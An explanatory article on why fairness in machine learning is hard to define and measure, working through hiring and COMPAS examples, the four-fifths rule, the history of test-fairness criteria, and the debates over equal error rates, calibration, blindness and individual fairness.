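# Why Fairness Is Hard to Define and Measure in Machine Learning

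## What a fairness test of a model compares

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether decisions based on a statistical model's predictions are just to the people they affect. Employers use such models to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and some US courts to estimate who will commit another crime. In a large technical literature, researchers try to answer the question with numbers. Usually, an auditor computes the same figure for two groups of people and looks at the gap. People who accept all such figures can still disagree about which of them matters. Researchers studying school and job tests had the same disagreement in the 1960s.

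### From a person's features to a decision

A model receives a list of numbers that describe a person, called *features*, such as years of experience, a 1 or 0 for whether the person has a certificate, and counts of the words in a résumé. It computes a score from these features, which in the simplest models is a weighted sum. Suppose a hiring model starts at 0.20, adds 0.05 for each year of experience and adds 0.15 for a trade certificate. An applicant with six years of experience scores 0.65 with the certificate and 0.50 without it.

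To set the weights, a developer collects the records of past workers and an *outcome* for each, here whether the person proved good at the job. A learning program then adjusts the weights until the scores match the outcomes as closely as possible. Larger models replace the weighted sum with a far more complicated calculation, but they still turn features into a score.

To turn scores into decisions, the employer chooses a *threshold*, say 0.60, and interviews everyone who scores above it. Of the two applicants, only the one with the certificate then gets an interview. With the same model and a threshold of 0.45, both would get one. A complaint about unfair treatment may therefore concern the scores, the threshold, or both.

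Few real models use only two features. *High-dimensional data* describe each case with hundreds to millions of numbers. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million, and software that processes résumés may turn each text into thousands. Nobody can explain every number in such a list, and many of them may be weakly correlated with a person's sex or age even if no single one records it.

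Most fairness tests divide people by a *protected attribute*, such as sex or age, and compare what happens to each group. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which unequal treatment needs a justification. An employer hiring someone to wire houses hardly has to justify preferring qualified electricians, but would have to justify preferring men. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 names race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and later laws added age and disability.

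### One hiring model and two verdicts

For example, an employer might use a model to choose which applicants to interview. Groups A and B each send in 1,000 applications. In A, 500 applicants are qualified for the job, and in B, 200 are. The model selects 400 applicants from A, 300 of them qualified, and 160 from B, 120 of them qualified. Five rates describe the result.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
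|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 160 / 1,000 = 16% |
| True positive rate | qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 300 / 500 = 60% | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
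| Positive predictive value | qualified people selected ÷ all people selected | 300 / 400 = 75% | 120 / 160 = 75% |

The employer can use this table to make a decent case that its selection is fair. In both groups, a qualified applicant has a 60% chance of getting an interview, and an applicant selected for an interview has a 75% chance of being qualified.

A critic can point to the second row, where an applicant from A is two and a half times as likely to get an interview as an applicant from B. The *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 16 / 40, or 0.4. The critic might add that the model selects one in five unqualified applicants from A but only one in twenty from B, which looks a lot like leniency towards A.

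The employer and the critic agree on the facts and the arithmetic but disagree about what an employer owes to applicants, so more data about these 2,000 applicants would not resolve their dispute. The employer takes the base rates as given and asks whether the model treated qualified people alike. The critic may object to the base rates themselves. If B's members had worse schools or were shut out of the training courses, then a model that accurately reflects the resulting difference in base rates also passes on the effects of that unequal access.

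### The four-fifths rule

Federal employment guidelines in the United States use the critic's ratio. *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies, contains a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which also appears in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010). If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The model in the example selects 400 people from A, so it would have to select at least 320 from B to meet this threshold, but it selects 160.

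A ratio below 0.8 is a warning, but it does not settle a legal case. US law on disparate impact covers practices that burden one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. Once a plaintiff has shown that a selection procedure causes the disparity, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The critic's figure therefore starts the legal argument, while the employer's defence depends on something closer to the other rows of the table. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

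The EEOC may soon withdraw the rule. In its July 2026 regulatory agenda, the agency said it intended to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the EEOC's own standard but not change the statute, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact, as the National Law Review points out.

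### Defining, measuring and detecting

In the hiring example, the only difficulty is that people disagree about how to define fairness. An actual audit involves two more difficulties, and people often argue about one of the three while believing they are arguing about another.

One is *measuring*, which means finding a recorded quantity that stands for what the definition mentions. The example stipulates who is qualified, but no employer has a record of that. An employer may have supervisors' ratings of the people it hired in earlier years and nothing on the people it turned away. Suppose the ratings were harsher on members of B for the same work, so that 300 applicants from B are qualified but the records show only 200, and the model rejected the 100 whom the records missed. The true positive rate in B is then 120 out of 300, or 40%, and the employer loses its best argument, though its records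 still show 60%. Robert Guion, a psychologist who studied hiring, saw the problem in 1966. He held that people with equal probabilities of success on the job should have equal probabilities of being hired. But, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), an employer can observe success or failure after hiring someone and can never observe a probability of success. The employer has to estimate that probability with a model, which may have faults of its own.

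The other is *detecting*, which means telling from a limited number of cases whether the quantity is really off. Suppose the true chance of selection is 40% in both groups, and an auditor samples ten applicants from each. Chance alone will push the lower selection rate below four-fifths of the higher one in about two samples out of three. With 1,000 applicants from each group, this would happen less than once in a thousand samples. Small samples also hide real gaps. In the hiring example, the true rates are 40% for A and 16% for B, but with ten applicants from each group, about one sample in six would show B doing at least as well as A.

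The EEOC's 1978 guidelines make allowances for small samples. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's may not count as adverse impact if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. None of these provisions corrects for bias in how outcomes are recorded, and with biased outcomes, a million records will only give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

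### How researchers on tests met the same problem

A test such as an exam is a simple model. Its questions are the features, its total is the score, and its pass mark is the threshold. Hutchinson and Mitchell observe that much of the mathematics therefore carries over between testing and machine learning.

Large-scale testing in the United States began in the First World War, when army psychologists examined about 1.7 million men. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) reports that average scores differed between Black and white recruits, and that the psychologists Henry Goddard and Carl Brigham, who had worked on the test, republished such differences as arguments for eugenics. A gap in average scores cannot support that conclusion, because it may come from the test, from the conditions in which people grew up, or from both. Anne Anastasi, an authority on testing, wrote in 1961 that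 comparing groups by their scores can directly show only how the groups differ under existing cultural conditions.

The Civil Rights Act made the fairness of tests an urgent question. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, partly because its five-minute screening test did not account for cultural disadvantage. The state's supreme court then found that Myart had passed the test, and declined to rule on whether the test was fair. Meanwhile, researchers wanted a definition of fairness they could compute.

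In 1966, T. Anne Cleary defined test bias in terms of prediction. Her method uses the line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. If that line consistently predicts grades too high or too low for the members of one group, the test is biased with respect to that group. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT, the college admission test, at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. This could mean that the test favours Black students, but Hutchinson and Mitchell raise another possibility, that both the SAT and the grades are biased against them, the grades more so.

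In 1971, Thorndike objected to this trust in the outcome measure. He also considered whether a test was used fairly, rather than only whether the test itself was fair. An acceptable test could have an unfair pass mark, and an employer might need a different pass mark for each group. His criterion was that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group.

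In the same year, Darlington put the rival ideas into one notation, which made their differences clear. The notation uses correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together. Suppose group membership correlates with job performance at 0.2, and test scores correlate with performance at 0.5. The rival ideas disagree about how strongly a fair test's scores may then correlate with group membership.

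- On Cleary's definition the answer is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4.
- On Thorndike's it is 0.2, the same as for performance itself.
- On a third, under which group membership must have no bearing on scores among people who perform equally well, it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.
- On a fourth, which Darlington called "starkly simple", it is zero.

These formulas assume that the quantities follow a bell curve. As a test gets worse at predicting performance, Cleary's definition allows it a stronger link with group membership, while the third definition allows a weaker one. Darlington proved that a test can satisfy both Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria only if it predicts performance perfectly or the groups do not differ in performance.

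In 1973, Cole proposed that qualified people should have the same chance of selection in every group. Linn described a criterion that instead compares the share of selected people who succeed in each group. In 1976, Petersen and Novick examined definitions that require two rates to match across groups at once, either for people who can do the job and people who cannot, or for people who get the job and people who do not. Several of these authors were exploring possible definitions and did not recommend all of them. Their definitions split evenly on the hiring example.

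| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike | selected ÷ qualified | 0.8 | 0.8 | fair |
| Cole | true positive rate | 60% | 60% | fair |
| Linn | positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | fair |
| Petersen and Novick, by qualification | true positive rate; share of unqualified people rejected | 60%; 80% | 60%; 95% | unfair |
| Petersen and Novick, by decision | positive predictive value; share of rejected people who are unqualified | 75%; 67% | 75%; 90% | unfair |
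| Darlington's fourth | selection rate | 40% | 16% | unfair |

By then the participants doubted that statistics could choose among the rows. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's value system is deeply involved in any judgement of fair use, and Linn complained two years later that the models contained unstated values. Petersen and Novick wanted to drop parity between groups and ask which selection policy did the most good, counting the reduction of disadvantage as a good. After a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 1976, work on quantitative definitions largely stopped. Test makers continued to check individual questions, which was easier but did not resolve the dispute over selection. They checked whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer a question correctly.

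Officials still had to select people, and in 1981 the US Employment Service began to rank each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice that critics called race-norming. In the hiring example, race-norming would give each group 280 of the 560 interviews, although B has only 200 qualified applicants. The practice became controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

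In 2001, Cole called the results of this research "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair. Machine learning researchers took up the question about ten years later, mostly without knowing the earlier work, and arrived at several of the same formulas. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that Cole's 1973 criterion is identical to equality of opportunity, which computer scientists published in 2016. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) consider the debate unresolved after sixty years.

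## The view that fairness is a statistical property of predictions

Most machine learning researchers who took up the question after 2010 assumed, like the test researchers before them, that an auditor can judge whether a model is fair by comparing its predictions with what happened. The auditor needs to know each person's group, prediction and outcome, but not the model's inner workings. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call fairness criteria that use only this information *oblivious*. An outsider can apply them to a product whose formula the seller keeps secret. Hardt and colleagues also proved that these criteria are limited, because two situations can differ in ways that seem to matter for fairness and still produce identical statistics.

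*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven criteria of this kind. Most of the argument concerns three, which are easier to compare with some notation. Let G be a person's group, Y the outcome (1 if the person has it, 0 if not), S the score, and D the decision (1 if the model marks the person positive, 0 if not). P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the model marks a member of group a positive.

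### Equal selection rates

The simplest criterion is that the model selects the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Computer scientists usually call this demographic parity. Its formula does not include the outcome Y, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the record of outcomes. An auditor who thinks supervisors' ratings are prejudiced can still compare the groups' interview rates. The criterion also appeals to people who believe the groups would be equally qualified if they had had the same chances. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) rejects it as a definition of fairness, but grants that different standards for different groups can sometimes do good. A bank might use them to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might gain from a more diverse student body.

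Equal selection rates become a problem when need or qualification actually differs between groups. Suppose a clinic has 200 places for treatment and a test that is never wrong. In one group of 1,000 people, 150 are ill, and in another group of 1,000, only 50 are. Equal selection rates would give each group 100 places, so the clinic would turn away 50 ill people from the first group and treat 50 healthy people from the second. Hardt and colleagues point out that requiring equal selection rates rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

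Critics also object that requiring equal selection rates permits carelessness. An employer could choose the best men and draw the women's names from a hat, and would pass as long as the same percentage of each group was selected. This can happen without malice if the model has learned from thousands of men's records and only a few women's. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that the group chosen at random will then build a bad track record, which seems to justify treating it worse next time.

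Tolan describes a modified version that requires equal selection rates only among people with the same legitimate characteristics, X:

P(D = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D = 1 | X = x, G = b)

This solves the clinic's problem, because illness is an obviously legitimate reason for treatment. What belongs in X is much less obvious for a job. The employer and the critic in the hiring example would probably disagree about whether to include a diploma, and the formula doesn't determine who is right. A gap in raw selection rates is crude even as a warning sign. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths rule will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss some that need it.

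### The dispute over COMPAS

The other two criteria became famous through an argument about a risk score. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. It uses criminal records and a questionnaire with no questions about race. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept those who were scored before trial, and matched them with court and jail records. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, which is not quite the same as committing a crime. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to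 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. The counts below come from ProPublica's analysis of errors.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 2,174 / 3,696 = 59% | 854 / 2,454 = 35% |
| Medium or high score, among people who did not reoffend | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
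| Low score, among people who did reoffend | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Reoffended, among people with a medium or high score | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

ProPublica relied on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not to get a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who did to get a low score.

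Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates and that the right comparison was the last row, where the groups come out nearly equal. Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, analyzed the same data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and similarly concluded that a given score means roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race. They found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores.

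Both sides counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who got a medium or high score and did not reoffend make up 45% of all Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of those who got such a score. For the 349 white defendants who got such a score and did not reoffend, the corresponding shares are 23% and 41%. The error rate is therefore higher for Black defendants among people who did not reoffend, but slightly higher for white defendants among people who got a medium or high score.

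The two sides also argued about methods. Flores and colleagues objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that this makes the disparity larger in relative terms, about three to one. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record. Flores and colleagues replied that this analysis was backwards because it used later arrests to predict an earlier score. Their most damaging point for the county was that Broward was using the scale on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people already on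 probation or parole.

Better methods would not have ended the dispute, because when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can both be calibrated within each group and have equal error rates across them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) restates this result from earlier proofs. People therefore had to ask which criterion fairness requires.

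### Equal error rates

ProPublica's complaint corresponds to a criterion with two parts:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The first line equates true positive rates, and the second equates false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues call the pair equalized odds. They call the first line alone equal opportunity, which they intend for cases where a positive decision is a benefit, such as a loan for people who would repay it.

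A perfect predictor always meets the criterion, so the main objection to equal selection rates doesn't apply. The criterion is morally appealing because it treats people alike when they are alike in the relevant respect. If two borrowers would both repay, a lender who claims to care only about repayment has no excuse for giving one a better chance because of group membership. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. A model that works well only for the majority fails the criterion, so the company has to accept the losses from its poor predictions or collect better data. They also showed how to meet the criterion without retraining a model. The company keeps the model's scores but sets a separate threshold for each group, and to match both rates it may also have to decide some cases by lottery.

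In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a more cautious version of this view. She argues that what a score means for each group bears on what a judge should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. So she looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may indicate that a decision-maker tolerates one kind of mistake more readily in one group. In ProPublica's data, there are about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman treats such a disparity as an important reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness itself.

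That caution is wise, because error rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same rule. Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is 50% or more. Groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and every defendant has a risk of either 60% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk (all detained) | 500 | 200 |
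| Of these, would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk (all released) | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, would not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 80 / 720 = 11% |

The court has used one threshold and estimated every risk correctly, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in A because more of A's members are at high risk. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A double standard shows up at the margin, among people close to the threshold, where members of one group go free and equally risky members of another do not. An error rate averages over everybody, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on both how strict the rule is and how risk is distributed in the group.

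To raise B's false positive rate to 33%, the court would have to detain 200 of B's low-risk defendants, who have the same 20% risk as the 500 people in A whom it releases. Alternatively, it could release about two thirds of the high-risk defendants in A and still detain all of those in B. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that demanding equal false positive rates always means demanding a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, whatever the decision is about. If Broward used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of arrest, equal false positive rates would require Black defendants to have higher scores than white defendants to get the money.

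Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated how equalising false positive rates would affect real defendants. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose that society will detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates under that trade-off is to detain white defendants whose risk is at least 17% and Black defendants whose risk is at least 31%. (The paper gives these two thresholds the other way round, but its account of who is harmed fits only this order.) This would detain more white defendants than the 25% threshold justifies. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it would also harm Black communities, because more high-risk defendants would return to them and victims of violent crime mostly know their attackers.

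Corbett-Davies and Goel also cast doubt on the argument about incentives. Among both Black and white defendants, their model ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not about three times in four, so the gap in false positive rates did not come from poorer information about Black defendants. When the researchers blurred the scores of Black defendants, the gap shrank, and it closed once those scores were barely better than chance. A company could therefore pass the test by making its predictions worse. Police could help it pass by arresting more Black people for minor drug offences. If a court released these low-risk defendants and they did not reoffend, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because its denominator had grown, although Black people as a group would be worse off.

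Long tries to undercut the criterion's remaining appeal with an example about marking. In one class 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in another 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in the second, of which 4 are wrong. So 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A got a B in the first class, compared with 4 of the 10 in the second. Filbert, who deserved an A but got a B in the second class, complains that being in that class made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert may complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the class, because a B was equally likely to be correct in both.

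### Calibration and a single threshold

Long's reply relies on the third criterion, which is that a score means the same thing in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

If the model gives people a score of 70%, then 70% of them in each group should have the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Hedden suggests that fairness may require only the weaker version, since whether the rate matches the score is a matter of accuracy. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not percentages, so only the weaker version applies to them.

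Long explains what goes wrong without calibration. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and a judge who does not know this detains everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being jailed needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The result is the same as if the judge had accurate scores and openly set a lower threshold for Black defendants.

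The criterion's defenders usually combine it with a single threshold, which Corbett-Davies and Goel derive from costs and benefits. Let r be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, b the benefit of preventing the crime, and c the cost of detaining a person. The average benefit of detention is r × b, so detention is worthwhile only if r × b ≥ c, or r ≥ c / b. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. The threshold is the same for everyone if b and c are, but they may not be. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that detention before trial does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, and that this could justify separate thresholds. But that argument depends on the harm done by mistakes and would hold even if base rates were equal.

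Calibration sometimes requires a model to use a protected attribute. In Broward, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates the danger from women, and a court that relied on it would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate scales for men and women for this reason. COMPAS as Broward used it was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, and its defenders in 2016 were responding only to a charge of racial bias.

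A dishonest user can also meet the criterion. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and so scores people only by neighbourhood. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk of default is 10% or less. In the South neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 5% risk and half a 25% risk, whatever their race, so the average is 15%. In the North neighbourhood, nine in ten have a 5% risk and one in ten a 25% risk, so the average is 7%. The bank uses the neighbourhood average as each applicant's score, so it refuses everyone in South.

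| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in South (score 15%, all refused) | 800 | 200 |
| Live in North (score 7%, all accepted) | 100 | 900 |
| Have a true risk of 5% | 490 | 910 |
| Of these, refused | 400 (82%) | 100 (11%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 15% of applicants in South and 7% in North default, whether they are Black or white. The bank has also applied a single threshold. But it has refused 400 Black applicants who were as safe as those it approved, because it ignored their incomes and credit histories. This closely resembles *redlining*, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Ignoring individual information can also protect a favoured group. If a court gave every white defendant the average risk score for white defendants, and that average fell below the threshold for detention, it would never detain a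 white defendant, and its scores would still be calibrated.

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that calibration is desirable but gives only a weak guarantee. They want decisions to apply one threshold to the most accurate estimate of each person's risk that the available information allows. This standard is stronger, but it loses much of the convenience of statistical criteria, because an auditor who sees only groups, scores and outcomes cannot tell that the bank had applicants' incomes and ignored them.

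Other writers also doubt that a lack of calibration shows unfairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think it implies an unfair bias in ordinary hiring, where no algorithm is involved. A modified version of Long's marking example shows why. Suppose the teacher gives a B to one in ten papers that deserve an A, and an A to one in five papers that deserve a B, in both classes. If 20 papers in the first class deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, then 8 of the 10 Bs given are right, or 80%. If those numbers are reversed in the second class, 16 of the 17 Bs are right, or 94%. The error rates are equal, but a B is more likely to be right in the second class. To restore calibration, the teacher would have to take into account which class a student was in, which few students would consider fairer.

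Bothmann, Peters and Bischl argue in *What Is Fairness?* (2022) that a model cannot be unfair in itself, because only actions towards people can be fair or unfair. They still consider accurate estimates of each individual's risk essential, since a court that acts on wrong estimates will treat equals unequally.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden tries to settle the matter with a case in which nobody could suspect unfairness. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the chance on the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No method can be expected to predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

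Suppose room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as expected from their labels, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Selection rate (heads predicted) | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
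| True positive rate | 9 / 10 = 90% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |

Every comparison below the first row is unequal. The method violates ten of Hedden's eleven criteria and satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden reasons that if the method is perfectly fair, none of those ten can be a necessary condition of fairness. The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the unequal results. The results differ because room A has clear cases and room B has coins that are close to fair, which is another instance of infra-marginality.

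Hedden's argument is valid, and it refutes the demand for equal error rates across every possible grouping of people. It does not refute the narrower demand for equal error rates across groups with a history of mistreatment, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B for being there. The room also has no influence on the coins, whereas race can affect both what people do and what goes into their records. Hedden acknowledges these differences, and also that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk, but replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about necessary conditions. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position.

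Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied directly in a paper that Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label states the chance for that particular coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on the records of other people who resembled the defendant in whatever ways the developer chose to record. A fairness criterion that is unnecessary when the true chances are known may still matter when a prediction about one person is based on what others did.

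In one of Hedden's own variations, which comes closer to that situation, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all those in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B, so a calibrated predictor has to judge people by their room. Hedden thinks this may be a real dilemma but, if forced to choose, would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration.

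## The view that fairness means treating similar people alike

In Hedden's last case, a calibrated predictor has to judge people by the room they are in, and many people would call that unfair in itself. On their view, a decision-maker owes fairness to each person, so equal averages across groups are the wrong measure. In the earlier example, an employer picks the best men and draws the women's names from a hat. The selection rates are equal, but an excellent woman has the same chance as a weak one, while an equally excellent man is certain of an interview.

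The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Bothmann and colleagues base their account of fairness on this principle and point out that no two people are equal in every respect, so someone always has to decide which differences matter. To apply it, computer scientists have tried hiding the protected attribute from the model, measuring how similar two people are, and asking how the same person would have fared as a member of another group.

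### Blindness to the protected attribute

The simplest rule forbids the model to use the protected attribute at all. If x stands for a person's other features, a blind rule gives members of groups a and b the same decision whenever x is the same:

D(x, a) = D(x, b)

A rule against using attributes such as race or sex is easy to understand, and a developer can comply by deleting a column from the data. US constitutional law leans the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts are suspicious of government decisions that explicitly use race or sex, and demand a strong justification for them. The public may be even stricter. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 Americans with university degrees what a tool for predicting violent reoffending should take into account. Criminal history was acceptable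 to 91.5% of them, age to 35.5%, sex to 17.5% and race to 6%.

But deleting the column may achieve very little. Until the 1960s, literacy tests kept many Black Americans from voting without mentioning race. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call the general problem redundant encoding, meaning that other features contain the same information as the deleted one. They cite a study that used the stated preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Removing his own answer would have hidden little. In months of browsing records, the information may be spread over thousands of entries, none of which reveals it alone. Models can even detect race in medical images where doctors see no sign of it.

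Deleting all the proxies too would leave an employer with almost no information for judging applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that nearly every useful feature is somewhat correlated with a protected attribute, and that some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate.

Ignoring a protected trait can also lead to misjudging the people it is meant to protect. The COMPAS scores used in Broward County did not account for sex, and women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore argue that a rule that considered sex could detain fewer people, mainly by detaining fewer women, without reducing public safety. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the state's sex-specific tool because it made predictions more accurate, but the court did not decide whether the tool violated equal protection.

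This argument assumes that the records capture men's and women's reoffending equally well. It also applies to any attribute that improves predictions, including race, which very few people in Nguyen and colleagues' survey would have let the tool use.

### Individual fairness and its distance measure

Dwork and colleagues proposed the opposite of blindness. Their rule may use any information, but it must treat two people almost alike if they are almost alike for the purpose at hand. For a yes-or-no decision, let p(x) be the probability that person x gets a yes, and let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y, from 0 for people who are the same in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. *Individual fairness* then requires, for every pair of people,

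|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It says that two people's chances may differ by no more than the people do.

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for a loan and the distance between them is 0.1. If the bank approves Ana with probability 0.9, it must approve Ben with probability at least 0.8. If the distance were 0.7, Ben's probability could be as low as 0.2.

An ordinary cut-off breaks the condition. Suppose the bank approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, and Ana earns $40,100 while Ben earns $39,900. The distance between them may be 0.01, but Ana's chance of approval is 1 and Ben's is 0. To comply, the bank would have to raise the probability of approval gradually with income, which means deciding some applications near the middle at random. Many applicants would find that odd, though it is also hard to defend a rule that approves Ana and rejects Ben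 over a $200 difference in income.

The bank could also comply by refusing everybody, so Dwork and colleagues let it choose the rule that loses it the least money among those that satisfy the condition. A computer can find that rule efficiently when the list of people is not too long.

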